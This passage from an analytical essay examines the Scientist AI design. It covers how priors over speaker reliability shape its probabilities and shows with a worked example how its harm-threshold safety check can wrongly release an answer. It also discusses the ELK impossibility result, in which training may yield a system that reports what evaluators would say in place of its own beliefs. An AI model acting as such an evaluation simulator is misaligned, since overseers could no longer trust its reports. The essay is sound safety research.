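A defender of the design can reply that a Bayesian does not need to estimate T. The Bayesian can weight every possible T by its posterior probability and average the resulting answers, which avoids the error of choosing one T and treating it as certain.

Take again the two explanations for acceptance rates that run from 10% to 70%, when there is one statement about each claim: cautious speakers, with η from 0 to 1, and perfect speakers, with η from 0.1 to 0.7. If the prior gives the cautious explanation a weight w and the perfect one the rest, the probability that a claim with acceptance rate η̃ is true is

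w(η̃ − 0.1)/0.6 + (1 − w)η̃.

| Prior weight on cautious speakers | Acceptance rate 10% | Acceptance rate 46% | Acceptance rate 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 1 |

With equal prior weights on the two explanations, a claim that 70% of speakers assert gets a probability of 0.85. Bayes' rule changes the weights in proportion to how well each explanation predicted the data. Both explanations give every statement the same probability, so even a billion statements leave the weights unchanged. More text of this kind makes the estimate of 70% more precise, but the 0.85 still depends on the prior.

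A prior that favours short programs would probably not divide the weight equally, because each extra bit of length halves a program's prior probability. If describing cautious speakers takes ten more bits than describing perfect ones, the cautious program gets a weight of about 0.1%, and the claim gets probability 0.70. If the cautious program is ten bits shorter, perhaps because its claims can be simply true or false, the claim gets almost 1.00. Either answer would seem to be based on a huge amount of text, but it would come almost entirely from the choice of programming language and prior.

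If several speakers disagree about the same claim, they cannot all be perfectly accurate. But if error rates can vary from claim to claim, even unlimited answers cannot show whether a claim that 70% of speakers assert is true. If true and false are given equal weight, the claim has a 0.5 probability of being true.

The averaged answer is more cautious than one that assumes a single T, and it is right on average if the world is a random draw from the prior. It can still be overconfident in the actual world. If the speakers in the example are perfect, only 70% of the claims given a probability of 0.85 are true.

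This error also affects the design's safety check. Code around the network, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, estimates the probability of a specified harm if the system gives an answer and if it gives no answer. It withholds the answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a threshold α. Suppose the harm has a 5% probability if the system gives no answer, and the answer would recommend an action of a type that 70% of statements describe as safe. With equal weights, the estimated probability of harm is 15%, and the log-odds rise by 1.2. If the speakers are perfect, the real probability is 30% and the rise is 2.1. With α = 1.5, the system gives an answer that it should have withheld.

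The paper's safety theorem does not cover this case. It bounds the chance that training produces a network that understates harm compared with Pₙ. Bengio and colleagues state that their theorems do not establish whether Pₙ itself identifies the hazards.

### From verified facts to contested claims

Verified facts can change the weights on the two explanations. Speakers deny 30% of true claims under the cautious explanation and none under the perfect one, so a single denial of a claim verified as true eliminates the perfect explanation. If ten randomly chosen true claims were all asserted, the odds of the cautious explanation fall by a factor of about 35 (1/0.7¹⁰). This leaves open whether facts from mathematics and measurement can also shift the weights for contested subjects.

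People verify what is easy to verify, so verified claims are not a random sample. Many contested claims have no chance of being checked, so reweighting cannot correct for the selection. The selection would be harmless under the class-conditional assumption that error rates depend only on the true label, but annotators' error rates varied even among photographs of the same kind of animal. People may get arithmetic wrong through carelessness and politics wrong through loyalty or self-interest, so a good record in one is limited evidence of reliability in the other.

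Suppose a source is right about 95% of checkable claims. On contested claims, half of which are true, its accuracy might also be 95%, or it might be 60%. If both are equally likely, a contested claim it asserts has a 0.775 probability of being true. More statements from this source alone would not show which accuracy is correct, because it would assert half of the contested claims either way.

A second, equally accurate source would help show how accurate both are if their errors are independent. The two would agree on 90.5% of contested claims if both are 95% accurate, and on 52% if both are 60% accurate, so a few dozen claims would be enough to distinguish these cases. But two sources from the same political camp might agree 90% of the time and both be wrong, so the test is unreliable for politically contested claims, where it would matter most.

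The paper's requirement that causal mechanisms stay the same over time does not fill this gap. It implies that whatever produced past events will also produce future ones, but not that the process behind statements about chemistry also produces statements about economic policy. The earlier experiments with fine-tuned models show that a network can carry a source's reliability over to new claims, and does so when the training data reward it. They do not show that real sources are as reliable on new claims as they were on earlier ones.

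Verified facts can also bear on a contested claim directly, without an estimate of anyone's reliability. Bengio and colleagues expect the posterior to weigh competing theories by how well they fit the observed evidence. Suppose each of five independent measurement results has probability 0.8 if a disputed theory is true and 0.4 if it is false. Observing one result doubles the theory's odds, and observing all five raises its probability from 50% to 97%. Once the theory is nearly certain, people's earlier statements about it help estimate their error rates on disputed subjects.

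*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) contains an example of such a check. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846 Johann Galle observed the planet with a telescope, about one degree from its calculated position. Anyone who had made a claim about the planet beforehand could then be marked right or wrong. Disputes that measurement later settles are probably easier than those that remain open, so the error rates would still be estimated from a selected sample, but a more relevant one than arithmetic.

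The system has no such help with claims that lack observable consequences. It has only behaviour and statements as evidence of a person's private intentions. Bengio and colleagues say the system can record who said what about morality, but they offer no guarantee that it will converge on the moral truth.

### The impossibility result

Even perfect feedback on checkable claims may not determine how a system responds to uncheckable ones. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to train an AI system to report what it believes, even about things its developers cannot observe. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about a system's behaviour can guarantee that the system reports what it believes. They say their results also apply to Scientist AI, although it is not an agent.

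In one model, an evaluator has a best guess about each question, and the system earns a reward when its answer matches that guess. An honest system gives the answer it considers most probable, while an evaluation simulator gives the answer the evaluator would consider correct.

Their first theorem states that if evaluators make learnable mistakes during training, every system that earns the highest possible reward is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if, given what the system can observe, the evaluator's most likely answer differs from the most likely truth. The cautious raters make such a mistake on a claim with η = 0.6, since they accept it only 46% of the time. If their error rates were 20% on both true and false claims, none of their mistakes would be learnable. The theorem's result is the same as that of uncorrected training on noisy labels, but in a setting where the system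 has beliefs of its own.

The second theorem, the impossibility result, assumes that the evaluator never errs during training. Suppose engineers train a system to judge whether code is correct, using only programs simple enough for them to judge perfectly. "Is this code correct?" and "would the engineers call it correct?" then have the same answer for every training example, but different answers for a program with a bug too subtle for the engineers to find. If the training method doesn't favor one system over another when both perform equally well in training, it may produce one that predicts what the engineers would say.

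The results depend on several assumptions:

- The reward depends only on things that the developers can observe.
- The system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and each question refers clearly to one of them.
- For the impossibility result, the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside the training conditions, and the training method is indifferent between all systems that perform optimally in training.
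- For the first theorem, the system's answers affect nothing except its reward, and the best way of answering changes with the circumstances. The theorem then holds for almost all environments.

Scientist AI could avoid the impossibility result only if it is not indifferent. In that design, the program that decides which records are verified facts takes the place of the evaluator. "X is true" could come to mean "X would pass verification", and the two meanings agree on every factual record. But Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that reaches its minimum only when the network matches Pₙ on every question, including those with no factual record. A network that learned the wrong meaning would then have a higher loss, provided that Pₙ uses the right one.

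The data cannot ensure that the hidden variable means truth rather than what human checkers would conclude, because both meanings fit the factual records. Which one the system learns depends on the prior and on consistency with everything else it has learned. A preference for short descriptions favours truth if the wrong meaning requires a separate description of the checkers. But a model that predicts what people write already needs to describe how people check claims, and reusing that description may add very little length. The theorem shows only that training *may* produce the wrong system, so it does not refute the compression argument, but it does mean that this argument, or something like it, is needed as a reason to expect the right one.

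Bengio claims a more limited form of honesty than a solution to ELK would provide. He says the system might fail to report things it could deduce, but with enough data and computation its confident answers would be reliable. The 2026 paper calls this epistemic caution. With a margin of 0.1, a failure is a question on which the network's probability is above 0.95 while the posterior's is below 0.9, or the network's is below 0.05 while the posterior's is above 0.1. The paper proves that such failures become vanishingly rare as training continues.

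The proof assumes that the network converges to the posterior on the questions users will ask. This is a strong assumption for programs with subtle bugs, which differ from anything in the verified records. Caution is also measured against Pₙ, so a posterior that is confidently wrong does not count as a failure. Bengio and colleagues say that ELK is only partly solved, because the network might have internal representations it cannot express as statements.

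The theorem does not address another difficulty. Friedl and colleagues assume that questions have a shared meaning, but in Scientist AI, training also has to establish what the hidden statements mean. A system that describes the world in terms very different from ours might have no variable that corresponds to a question we ask.

### How to test the design

The 2026 paper on Scientist AI contains no experiments, but it proposes several:

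- Read samples of the Explainer's hidden statements, and compare the network's answers about whether X is true with its answers about who would assert X.
- Ask pairs of questions that differ only in whether they concern a fact or an assertion.
- Check that answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation, and that they respect contradictions and logical consequences.
- Ask factual questions on subjects where the training data contained mostly communication acts.

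The paper also suggests fine-tuning an existing language model with the new objective and contextualized data to provide evidence of how the approach compares in safety and reasoning. Failing the consistency tests would be strong evidence against the design, but passing them would be weaker evidence for it, because common opinion is also mostly stable under paraphrase and translation. Bengio suggested in his talk that evaluations could compare the hidden variables' meaning with the meaning an ordinary language model gives them. But an ordinary model has learned from much the same text, so it might confuse truth with common opinion in the same way.

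The last test on the list comes closest to testing the disputed premises, particularly if the questions have known answers. Researchers could choose a field with verified answers and remove those answers from the training data, leaving what people said about the field and verified facts from other fields. They could then measure how often the network's "X is true" matches the facts when common opinion is wrong. Small models trained on mathematics with coherent false rules gave the correct and false answers about equal probability, so the same kind of corpus would provide a baseline. Success would show that error rates transfer between fields people can check, which is indirect evidence about fields they can't check.
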